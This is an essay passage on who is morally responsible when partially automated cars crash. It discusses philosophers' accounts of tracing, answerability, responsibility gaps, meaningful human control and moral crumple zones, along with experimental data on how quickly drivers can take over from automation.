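Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. He couldn't avoid hitting the pedestrian at that moment, but we still hold him responsible because he could control whether he got drunk. Fischer and Tognazzini call this *tracing* responsibility back from the accident to an earlier action. It works only if the person controlled the earlier action and could reasonably be expected to know its likely results. Dan meets both conditions, since everyone knows or should know what alcohol does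 to driving. A user who reads messages while supervising a car usually meets them too.

Blaming the user raises the question of what exactly they had to foresee. Few people who pick up a phone think their car will squeeze past a cyclist beside a parked van. Fischer and Tognazzini discuss a similar difficulty in an example by the philosopher Manuel Vargas. At 15, Jeff decides to become a jerk because he thinks this will make him popular with girls. It works, and he stays a jerk. Years later, as a manager, he lays off employees in a cruel way. By then, we may assume, he can't behave differently, and at 15 he could not have known he would ever lay anyone off. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he could have known he would treat some people badly, and that this is enough to make him responsible. Similarly, people who get drunk are responsible for what they do afterwards even if they could not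 have predicted the details.

If this is right, it is enough for users to know that an unwatched car is dangerous, and inattentive users are not excused merely because an open decision was hard to predict.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say that drivers may be responsible for their own alertness. They consider requiring users who are not alert to pull over, with alertness monitors to help, but doubt that this would work. They also reject moral luck, which implies that if two supervisors read messages on their phones for five seconds on the same stretch of road and only one car kills a pedestrian, both supervisors deserve the same blame because they took the same risk. Nagel would blame the unlucky one much more. On either view, both are at fault, and the state can truthfully say that the unlucky one's inattention led to a death, provided that an attentive user would have prevented it.

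### When attention fades by itself

A user may choose to pick up a phone, but attention can also fade without any choice. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a captain slips into a daydream and crashes her boat. She did not decide to daydream, and she made no earlier choice that she could have expected to end in a crash, so we cannot trace her responsibility back to such a choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, if people are responsible in such cases only for what they foresaw or could have foreseen, we may have to revise many ordinary judgements of blame.

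Murray and Vargas (2020), in *Vigilance and control*, have a different explanation of why we can be culpable for unwitting omissions, many of which they treat as failures of vigilance. People should be vigilant to a degree that suits what they are doing, and the self-control this takes is valuable, so we can blame someone who falls short. On a related view, a person can be to blame for not noticing something if she ought to have noticed it, was able to and had a fair opportunity.

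These accounts fit a user who drifts off after two minutes in a busy street better than one who drifts off after two hours on an empty motorway. If people in general cannot stay alert for that long with nothing to do, the second user could not either, and we should not expect it of him or her. We can only find out how long people can stay alert through experiments.

Users who have learned from experience that their attention lapses can be responsible for what they do about it. Someone who has noticed that their mind wanders after half an hour can take a break or drive manually for a while. If they carry on regardless, they are a bit like someone who knows they forget birthdays but never writes them down.

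But if everyone's attention fades unless they leave the automation off, users can be blamed only for switching it on. Blaming a user for a crash on that ground comes close to Scenario B, because the user did what every other user did and was unlucky. The manufacturer has less of an excuse, because it can find out how quickly users lose concentration before selling them a car that needs constant watching.

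The safety driver in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe shows how the two kinds of fault can combine. Ryan and colleagues consider her blameworthy for monitoring poorly and intervening late. They also find that Uber underestimated *automation complacency*, the tendency to pay less attention to a system one trusts, and did not monitor how alert she was. An earlier warning would have given her more time. They conclude that other people's failures had arguably increased the burden on her. This makes it easier to assign some of the blame to others, but she still bears part of it because she was a test driver whose job was to watch.

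### Decisions that an attentive user could not have stopped

Prior fault can explain a crash only if paying attention would have made a difference. In Dan's case, the pedestrian might have stepped out so late that a sober driver would have hit her too. Dan would still be to blame for driving drunk, but his drinking would not explain her death. Story also includes this condition when he calls a user blameworthy for a crash that would not have happened without the user's negligence. Even Nagel's speeding driver could have stopped if he had driven more slowly.

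We should therefore compare an inattentive user with an ordinary attentive one. With the cyclist beside the parked van, an attentive user had about 1.3 seconds to react. If most attentive people would have reacted in time, a user on the phone is to blame for the collision. If almost none would have, the user is to blame for using the phone, but it is false to say that this caused the cyclist's injuries. Often nobody will know which is true, and a state that takes the defamation argument seriously should then convict the user only of the inattention.

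Open decisions also make it harder to tell when to intervene. If a car approaches a red light without slowing down, the user knows that it is breaking a clear rule. But if it starts to steer around a cyclist, there is no rule for when the pass has become too close. The user will spend some of the 1.3 seconds deciding whether anything is wrong, and may reasonably think that the car has detected something they missed. An attentive user who hesitates for these reasons has not neglected a duty.

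But users can often foresee the situation even if they can't foresee the car's decision. Someone approaching a school at closing time knows that children may do unexpected things there, and can slow the car or take over well before any child appears. A user who leaves the software on when it is known to handle such situations poorly has had plenty of time to decide, and can be to blame even without ever looking away. A user with no reason to think they would drive better than the software is much less to blame, since taking over could make things worse.

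When harm is unavoidable, a user who intervenes would have to choose the victim. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who hold that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save and whom they should kill. If the public has made this decision, blaming a user for not overruling it would mean expecting one frightened person to make a better decision in a second or two.

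### Who should bear the risk

A person who is not to blame for a danger may still have to bear more of it than others. Kauppinen defends this view with two examples in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*. In one, three students race each other home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop, but she could steer onto the footpath, where she would hit a man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, even though it would endanger one person instead of three, because the students created the danger. In the other, three marathon runners end up in front of a car because misleading signs sent them the wrong way. They could not have known that they were putting anyone at risk, so their claim to safety is as strong as a passer-by's, and the driver should minimise the harm.

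Kauppinen calls the students *liable to harm*, meaning that they have lost their right not to be harmed in this way, not that they are legally liable. People can become liable to harm without deserving blame. They become liable if they voluntarily do something that carries a non-negligible risk of creating such a situation, are in a position to know about the risk, and could have done something else without unreasonable burden.

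Kauppinen then applies this to Jerry, who keeps his self-driving car maintained and updated. By a freak accident, it leaves the road and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or go into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to use a car knowing that cars sometimes endanger people, whereas sunbathing in a park is very unlikely to force such a choice on anyone. Kauppinen concludes that the programmer, who has no special obligation to either of them, should direct most of the risk towards Jerry. Because Jerry has been careful, his liability is low, so the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering him and 1/5 of endangering Janey.

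Kauppinen would not let users choose a setting that always saves them. It may be too much to ask drivers to steer into a ravine to save a stranger, but users can reasonably be asked to accept a tiny chance that their car will do so. This reasoning would also help with the Ethics Commission's hillside case, where a car must either go over a cliff or risk killing children. The user should bear most of the risk unless the children are responsible for the danger.

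Kauppinen presents his view as a reply to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. He argues that bad luck may not make users blameworthy, but that they can still be liable to harm, because the question is how to distribute risk fairly. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also want users to bear the costs of the risk, only collectively. Users can pay damages together, but if a car falls into a ravine, the people inside suffer the physical harm themselves. If every car followed Kauppinen's rule, however, all users would accept a similar small chance of being the unlucky one, which is close to the idea behind Scenario A.

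The weaker part of Kauppinen's argument is its requirement that using the car carry a non-negligible risk. If automated cars injured someone only once in 40,000 hours, and later even less often, the difference between Jerry and Janey would shrink, though a car could still do far more damage than a sunbather. The argument also does not address whether Jerry should have grabbed the wheel. We can think that his car should protect Janey first and still think that he is not to blame at all.

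Kauppinen does give one reason to keep users involved. People are fairly good at telling whether someone in the road is being reckless or has made an innocent mistake, and he doubts that software will soon be able to do this. He suggests that human drivers might have to take control where collisions with other people are likely, even if this led to more accidents overall. In a 2025 philosophy article, Max Parks raises a related worry about building moral rules into software, which he thinks fails where what matters is the quality of someone's attention and responsiveness. These are better reasons for having a person drive in such places than for having one supervise, since a supervisor whose attention has faded will not be very responsive.

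### Answering for a crash without being to blame

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that a user who is blameless for a fatal crash is still morally answerable for it. Most people would think something was missing if the user simply walked away. Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would show disrespect if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him what happened and what precautions he took, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

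Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did not violate that obligation. In one of his examples, a car owner, Dan, buys fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car's software mistakes a brief clearing for safe conditions and speeds up, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the tyres nor the software alone would have caused the crash. Kiener concludes that Dan and Carol, the engineer who designed the software, are both answerable for it. He offers this account as an alternative to the worry that nobody is responsible for harm done by AI.

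Some philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident did not reflect his judgement. But we can accept that he owes the parents an explanation whether or not we call this responsibility. Asking a user for an explanation is not yet blaming them, so it also avoids the problem of defamation.

Story adds that a blameless user should feel a special regret about having taken the car out, different from a bystander's sadness, and should be willing to apologise or make amends. Charlie, the Tesla owner, told Story he would feel "100% responsible" if he hit someone while not paying attention, and probably at least mostly responsible if he had been paying attention. If Charlie had been watching and could not have prevented the crash, he would not deserve most of the blame, but he would be right to think that the victim's family could expect to hear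 from him.

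## Who is responsible when control is shared between person and car

Charlie's answer leaves out the engineers who wrote his car's software. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) compares how two companies responded to crashes in 2016. In February, a Google test car ran into a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google said it bore "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the driver's seat. Tesla expressed sympathy for his family but said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars.

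Part of the difference is that the person in Google's car worked for Google. But a car that fails to detect a truck is not obviously under its user's control, whatever the company says, and philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, deserves blame in such cases.

### Nobody left to blame

A *responsibility gap* occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for being blamed. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow raised it in 2007 for automated weapons. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) summarizes the worry that no human has enough control over such a system, or enough awareness of its workings, to be fairly held responsible for what it does.

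According to Nyholm, Sparrow argues by elimination. The programmers of an automated weapon can't fully control or predict its behaviour, and the commanding officer's orders don't fully determine it. Sparrow thinks the weapon acts for reasons of its own, but that holding it responsible makes no sense because it cannot suffer from punishment.

We can rule out candidates for blame in the same way when a car passes too close to a cyclist beside a parked van. The engineers never saw this van or this cyclist, and if the software learned from examples, perhaps none of them chose the passing distance. The user saw the cyclist but had only about 1.3 seconds to stop the car, and the car itself can't deserve blame.

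People can be responsible even for things they can't predict. Nyholm imagines someone who uses dangerous equipment knowing that it runs on a randomising algorithm. That person is responsible for the harm it does. The car's manufacturer is in a similar position, since it could not have foreseen this cyclist but could have tested how its fleet passes cyclists in general.

Porter describes a harder case, in which Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car when it detours down a street striped with tree shadows. A small child runs out, and because of the flickering light the sensors take a few seconds to detect the child. The car then signals Jacinta to take over but leaves her too little time, and it hits the child. We can suppose that the engineers tested the sensors carefully and that nobody was negligent.

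Porter accepts that people like Jacinta and the engineers may lack control and knowledge when the harm happens, but denies that this leaves a responsibility gap. Both decided to delegate the driving to a machine, Jacinta by using the car and the engineers by designing and approving it for that use. The harm is therefore *attributable* to both, so we can ask how well they decided. They are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they weighed the risks without regard to moral values, or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk.

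On this view, Jacinta bears little blame if her car is at least as safe as her own driving, since shopping is a good enough reason to drive. A user who knowingly picked a mode that passes close to others is more to blame, and the manufacturer that offered it even more so.

Sometimes a terrible accident will happen even though nobody decided badly, and no one will be to blame, as in Bernard Williams's case of the faultless lorry driver. I would call this a responsibility gap only if blame were still called for, and I find it hard to see why it would be. People may still want to punish someone for the harm when nobody is a fitting target, which John Danaher calls a *retribution gap*. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed paying victims from a tax or compulsory insurance, but Nyholm points out that many people would not find this enough.

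### The car as a supervised worker

Nyholm thinks the gap looks so wide because philosophers imagine the car acting on its own. He sorts agents by what they can do. A very simple robot can pursue a goal, such as finding objects of a certain shape in a room and putting them in a bucket. More advanced agents also follow rules as they pursue a goal, and may be supervised by someone who can stop them. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend what it did or change how it acts. An automated car can pursue goals, follow rules and act under supervision, but it can't understand criticism or respond to it in these ways.

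He compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with toys while a parent looks on is acting alone, but a child who rakes leaves at a parent's request and under the parent's supervision is acting together with the parent, even if the child does nearly all the raking. The car is like the child raking leaves, because a person, not the car, decides to go to the grocery store. When an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we blame the adult, even if the child holds the gun.

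According to Nyholm, responsibility for what an automated car does depends on who oversees it. If the user supervises the car and would take over when necessary, the user is responsible, which is how Tesla saw it. If the designers monitor the car and keep updating it until it drives as they think it should, they are mainly responsible, as in Google's case.

Many cars on sale fit both descriptions, because the user watches the road while the manufacturer updates the software. Nyholm says that in a mixed case the traveller sets the goal and the company determines the means. He suggests questions to ask when dividing the responsibility, though he doesn't claim to know how to divide it. We can try these questions on the car beside the van, assuming it is partially automated.

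| Question | Answer for the car beside the van |
|---|---|
| Who is supervising the car? | The user |
| Who can start it, stop it or take over? | The user, but with about 1.3 seconds to stop it |
| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | The manufacturer's, within the mode that the user chose |
| Who is better placed to observe how it drives? | The user for this pass, the manufacturer for passes in general |
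| Who understands broadly how it works? | The manufacturer, and the user as far as the company has explained it |

The user wanted to get somewhere and the close pass was a means to that, so the manufacturer is mainly responsible for how close the car came. The user is responsible for supervising, and for having let the car drive on that street in that mode. This seems right to me, but we can't tell from the questions how much each answer should count. Nyholm adds that ownership and roles matter too, but this gives us more factors without a way to weigh them.

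Whether a car is a collaborator or only a complicated tool makes little difference here, because either way we will want to know who used it, who made it and what they knew. One may also doubt that a car can collaborate with anyone, since it is not aware that it is part of a joint project.

A bigger difficulty is the assumption that the user would take over if needed. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin objected to a duty to intervene because a person given the job of supervising may not be able to do it. A parent who has to watch a child rake leaves for eight hours without a break will miss something, and whoever set up the arrangement shares the blame. The manufacturer also supervises the car, but an update comes too late for a cyclist the car has already hit. Still, a company that knew of earlier close passes and changed nothing was already at fault before the collision.

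Nyholm concedes that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people completely lost control of a machine and could neither stop nor update it. He does not think today's cars are like that.

### Meaningful human control

Tesla could say that its customer was in control because he could have pressed the brake at any time. A similar problem came up in the debate about automated weapons, where critics feared that having a human somewhere in the chain of decisions would not be enough to prevent mistakes or to make anyone accountable. They demanded *meaningful human control* but left the term vague. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions:

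- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it behaves differently when those reasons are different.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and appreciates his or her own moral responsibility for what it does.

The name of the tracing condition recalls how we trace a drunk driver's responsibility back to the drinking. But the condition is stricter, because it requires somebody to understand the system before anything goes wrong. In both conditions, the "system" includes the people, the road and the traffic laws as well as the car.

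Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the conditions to cars that can drive themselves or be driven by a person. They contrast these conditions with John Michon's model from traffic psychology, which distinguishes planning a trip, choosing manoeuvres and operating the controls. If control at any one of these levels were enough, someone who had only entered a destination would be in control of the car. They think this standard is too low.

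They then look at the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The driver may not have understood the limits of the system, or his own limits as its supervisor, and the name "Autopilot" may have misled him. This is a typical way to fail the tracing condition. A manufacturer knows what its car can't do but passes the responsibility to users through terms and conditions. Users accept it but overestimate the car, so the people who feel responsible aren't the ones who know the car's limits.

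The result on tracking is mixed. The Tesla would have slowed down if the driver had braked, so it responded to his immediate intentions. But it did not respond to his intention to arrive alive. It failed to detect the truck, and it was not built to pull over when he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car better at doing what people have reason to want. A car that pulls over when its user stops paying attention briefly takes control of the driving from him, but it serves his purposes better.

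A car can also meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the car approaching the van reliably gives cyclists more room when they wobble, and waits when there isn't enough. It meets the tracking condition because it responds to the reasons that matter. But if the engineers don't know when this behaviour fails, and users believe it never does, nobody meets the tracing condition. Suppose instead that the car passes every cyclist at the same distance, and that an engineer knows this and accepts responsibility for releasing it. The tracing condition is now met, but the car fails the tracking condition. We know whom to blame if the car hits someone, but knowing this doesn't make the cyclist any safer.

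To help designers with tracking, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons by how directly they influence the car's movements. The intention to brake is *proximal*, the plan to get home is more *distal*, and the law is more distal still. Under one example policy they suggest, the car should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, a tired driver called John tries to drive past a wrecked car. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help, because the legal duty to rescue people overrides his plan to go home. They stress that they are not campaigning for such cars.

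The user's wish to get past the van quickly is the most proximal reason. It conflicts with the law against crossing the solid line and with the duty not to endanger the cyclist. Waiting respects both, so the car would wait, as it would under the principles of D'Amato and colleagues. But if a truck is coming up fast from behind, waiting may be dangerous too. The solid line is then a distal reason to stay, and safety is a distal reason to go. The ranking doesn't put either one first, so it doesn't settle what the car should do.

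We also have to decide whose reasons should count. A car that squeezes past a cyclist because its user is impatient is responding to a human reason. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that the car must instead track *normative* reasons, the ones that actually speak for or against an action, and that a design which tracks the wrong kind is morally problematic. I think that is correct, but it means we have to settle what the car should do before we can tell whether it is under meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about this. In 2026 researchers were still turning the theory into driving decisions, the subject of Suryana's dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026).

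The theory is more useful for judging designs than for dividing blame after a crash. If nobody both understood the car and accepted responsibility for it, we still have to ask whose fault that was. Often it will be the manufacturer's, because the manufacturer decides what to tell users and whom to sell to. In an interview with TU Delft, his university, Santoni de Sio said that a person who shares the driving must be "capable and willing" to do their part, and that monitoring a car is a new skill. Regulators who let people supervise cars without teaching them this skill are also partly responsible.

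### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares an operator who takes the blame for an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator protects the technology's reputation. Her main evidence comes from a nuclear plant and an airliner.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, more than a third of a reactor's uranium core melted in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not help, because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed they were closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps.

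Plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe but had kept the reactor running. A *Los Angeles Times* headline nevertheless read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described problems throughout the system, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. It did not count the errors of the people who designed the control room among those failures.

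Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus had begun to replace this type of sensor, but not yet on this plane. French investigators named several causes, while American news outlets focused on the pilots.

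Elish finds the same pattern in aviation law. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation, and courts have consistently upheld this, even though software now does most of the flying. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. So if a bad handover causes a crash, officially only the pilot can have failed.

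A regulator could treat the car beside the van in the same way by declaring that 1.3 seconds is enough and that the user is responsible for every later failure. A confirmation button would have a similar effect. Elish mentions that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers approve automated lane changes with the turn signal. If the user had tapped a button to approve the pass, the pass would look like the user's decision, but the user would still not know how much room the car was about to leave.

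These cases show that people can blame operators for accidents with much more complicated causes. The operators weren't necessarily innocent, and Elish says that their actions made the accident at Three Mile Island worse. She chose two famous accidents to explain an idea and did not take a sample, so the cases don't show how often people blame operators in this way. She also writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, and leaves legal theories of liability aside.

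She herself gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. This suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame just after a spectacular accident that it might seem they could have prevented, such as a crash with somebody in the driver's seat.

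Elish says automated cars will "probably" create moral crumple zones. She cites the Tempe crash, after which press coverage soon turned to the safety driver although the software had also failed. Ordinary users may be even more exposed to misplaced blame than pilots, since they have less training and seldom have four minutes to react. But some of them are more clearly at fault. The operators at Three Mile Island misread a confusing control room, whereas someone who watches videos at the wheel has chosen not to watch the road. Blaming that person is unfair only if the blame exceeds their share of the responsibility or hides the manufacturer's.

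The person blamed for an accident may even be in another car. Google reported that people had caused nearly all the accidents involving its test cars between 2015 and 2017. Many were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the test cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected. If so, those drivers took all the blame for collisions that the software's caution helped cause.

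### Losing touch with the cyclist

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh approaches the problem from the user's point of view. He starts from the familiar conditions of control and knowledge, but adds that we are responsible *to* other people and can only act on this if we notice them as people. Cars already make this harder because, at high speed and with everyone behind glass and metal, a driver may see only a vehicle to get around and not the person inside it.

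He thinks automation makes it worse. Someone who no longer steers becomes a kind of passenger, with less reason to watch the road, and may lose driving skills over time. Such a user may know that automated cars sometimes hit cyclists, but not that this cyclist has just looked over her shoulder and is about to pull out. The cyclist also can't tell what the car is about to do, as she might with a human driver.

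If he is right, the 1.3 seconds at the van make the user's chances look better than they are. A person who has been driving has probably watched the cyclist for some time and has some idea of what she will do. A supervisor who looks up when the car starts to steer has to work this out before responding. The manufacturer can make that easier or harder, for example through the design of the displays.

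Coeckelbergh's most pessimistic conclusion rests on the assumption that, as Nyholm quotes him, "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine". That is not true of partial automation, and Coeckelbergh allows that a user who keeps some of the driving may keep some of the responsibility. Responsibility also depends on whether the user drifted off or picked up a phone. Since his argument is about what people experience in cars, we should check it against what they notice. Some people may watch cyclists more closely when they don't also have to steer.

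### Reasons for blaming the operator anyway

There might be good reasons to hold operators responsible even if they have limited control. Blame gives people a reason to be careful. If users of automated cars knew they would never be blamed for a crash, more of them would sleep while the car drives. Elish quotes Elon Musk's related warning in 2015 that the technology had not reached the stage where "a driver can abdicate responsibility". Pilots accept final authority over their aircraft, and flying has become very safe.

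The threat of blame can only improve behavior that people can control. It may persuade a driver to put down a phone, but it can't shorten their reaction time, and it may do little to keep them alert after an hour with nothing to do. It can also make manufacturers less careful, because a company that expects its customers to take the blame has less reason to fix a car that passes too closely or to install a better attention monitor. Aviation's safety record doesn't settle whether blaming the operator makes people safer, because Elish credits much of that record to automation, and we don't know how safe flying would have been under a different rule about pilots' responsibility.

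Victims also have a claim to be heard. A cyclist who has lost a leg may reasonably feel that "the system failed" is no answer, and Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't be accountable to society in the same way. But that is a reason to find the humans who were actually responsible. Convicting a user who could not have prevented the crash gives the victim someone to resent, but it misrepresents what happened. She might prefer to know who set the clearance. She can also ask the user for an explanation, as Kiener says, and receive compensation without anyone pretending that the user was at fault.

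Elish also warns that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights. A user who accepts all the blame for the cyclist's injuries may never ask whether the car was defective, so a defect in its software could go unfixed and injure another cyclist.

### Facts that would change the verdict

Argument alone can show that sitting in the driver's seat is not enough for control, and that a manufacturer cannot give the user control by getting them to accept terms and conditions. It can also show that one party's blame does not reduce the other's. If the user was on the phone and the manufacturer knew that the car passed too close, each is to blame for their own wrong.

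It can't show how much control this user had. For the crash beside the van, we would need to know at least the following:

- *How quickly attentive users react.* If most of them need more than 1.3 seconds, the user was a supervisor in name only, and Nyholm's reason for holding supervisors responsible does not apply.
- *How long people can stay attentive.* This affects how much of a lapse we can blame on the user and how much on the manufacturer.
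- *What the user believed.* This depends partly on what the manufacturer had explained about the brisk mode.
- *What the manufacturer knew.* A record of earlier close passes would make it much harder to call the collision unforeseeable.

People who know exactly how the car behaves can still disagree about how long it should wait behind a cyclist, and how much risk to her is acceptable to avoid holding up traffic. But we can measure whether the user could have stopped the car in 1.3 seconds.

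## Experiments on whether drivers can take over in time

The user of the car approaching the van has about 1.3 seconds to press the brake. Researchers measure how long people need for such a response by putting them in a simulator or a specially equipped car, letting the automation drive for a while and then making something go wrong. The results don't show whether a particular user was paying attention, but they give some idea of what to expect from an attentive user.

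### The stages of a takeover

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues divide a takeover into stages. The driver perceives a signal (an alarm or the danger itself), works out what it means and chooses a response. The driver then moves their hands to the wheel or feet to the pedals, and steers or brakes. *Takeover time* runs from the signal to the first steering or braking. It doesn't measure how long the car takes to slow down or whether the driver chose the right response.

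To work out what a signal means, a driver needs *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is going on around the car and what the automation is doing. A driver who has been watching closely already knows that the oncoming lane beside the van is empty and that no truck is close behind, but one who hasn't must check both before choosing between braking and steering. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that a sudden failure may not leave enough time to regain this awareness.

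Drivers take time to regain full control after they first move the wheel. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a literature review by Banks, Shaw and Large, cites research in which drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after leaving partial automation.

### Watching when nothing happens

A supervisor also needs *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Banks and colleagues say that people are notoriously bad at this and become complacent when a system behaves well for a long time. The review cites Donald Norman's argument that automation is most dangerous when it works reliably most of the time.

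Users lose awareness when they turn to a phone or the entertainment system, and when their minds wander because supervising is monotonous. Mind-wandering is hard to detect afterwards because a daydreaming user may still be facing the road.

Takeover studies are a poor guide to how many minutes a reasonable person can supervise an automated car before attention fades. Zhang and colleagues expected longer periods of automation to affect takeover times but could not test this, because many studies did not record how long the automation had been driving.

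### The average takeover takes 2.7 seconds

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of people under each set of conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

| Conditions | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Level 2 | 2.14 s |
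| Level 3 and above | 2.80 s |
| High urgency (typically a collision within 8 seconds) | 2.25 s |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s |
| No device in the hands | 2.54 s |
| Device in the hands | 3.61 s |

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average seems to come from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so takeover time partly measures how rushed they were. Age made no clear difference, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious.

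At 100 km/h, a car covers about 75 m in 2.7 seconds, the average time users need to take over. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 48 m. A user who needs the average time will therefore hit anything that appears less than about 123 m ahead, unless there is room to steer around it.

At 50 km/h, the car covers 37.5 m in 2.7 seconds, and the van is only 30 m from where the car begins to steer. But 2.7 seconds is too pessimistic for an urgent situation in a Level 2 car. Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula that estimates takeover time from the circumstances. It gives about 2.2 seconds for high urgency, other road users nearby, no warning and no distracting task. The car covers about 30 m in that time, so it would reach the van just as the user touched the brake.

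Steering away from the cyclist would be quicker than stopping. If the car can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 0.7 seconds to move over by a metre, which leaves the user 1.5 seconds to start steering. That is still less than 2.2 seconds, although a fast driver might manage it. In a simulator study of 32 people, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the system reached its limit in a bend. Steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, including the time to get the hands to the wheel, and all 32 people ended up in the oncoming lane. In a second test, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of them failed to override it with the accelerator. The researchers had told half the participants about the system in the way a car's manual does. They designed the study to inform court cases, and they think the reaction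 times legally expected of drivers should be reconsidered.

These figures also help show whether prior fault, such as looking at a phone, caused a crash. In studies that directly compared people with and without a device in their hands, those with one took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Added to the 2.2 seconds, that makes about 3.5. So if the user has 3 seconds to respond to a danger, looking at a phone could easily cause the crash. If the user has only 1.3 seconds, most attentive people would also have been too late, so the phone probably made no difference.

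This estimate may make phone users look readier to take over than they are. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car asked the driver to take over, usually with a sound. A Level 2 car that is about to make a mistake may give no warning, and a user who is reading a message may not look up until the car has hit something. Only 62 of the averages come from Level 2, so we know least about the users who have to supervise the car.

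### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Reaction time matters less if the danger is visible well in advance, but people can see a danger and still not act on it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track. In two of them, 76 people supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes and then met an obstacle that the system would not avoid. Twenty-one of these drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

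*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes these 76 drives in detail. The test car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat secretly controlled the test car, so it was not really automated. The obstacle was a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Participants could see it from the top of a rise about 11 seconds before reaching it. The vehicle in front then hid the obstacle until swerving aside, which left participants about 3 seconds to respond. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

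The researchers explained to all the participants that they had to supervise and intervene, and gave objects in the lane as an example. Sixty of them learned this in a classroom. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder, and nearly everyone had their eyes on the road for the last two seconds.

Nearly all of the 21 drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. All 21 were among the 46 people who said they had trusted the car to handle the situation. None of the 26 with low trust crashed. Both groups typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, so the trusting drivers had generally noticed it just as early. But the low-trust drivers typically started to steer about 1.6 seconds after the vehicle in front began to move aside, while the high-trust drivers took about 2.4 seconds. About half of those who crashed never steered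 at all, and none of them braked.

Drivers gave these ratings after they had crashed or avoided the obstacle, which may have influenced their answers. A driver who has just hit a garbage bag has a motive to say they trusted the car. But that motive would not explain why some drivers watched the bag approach and kept their hands in their laps.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 participants who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go.

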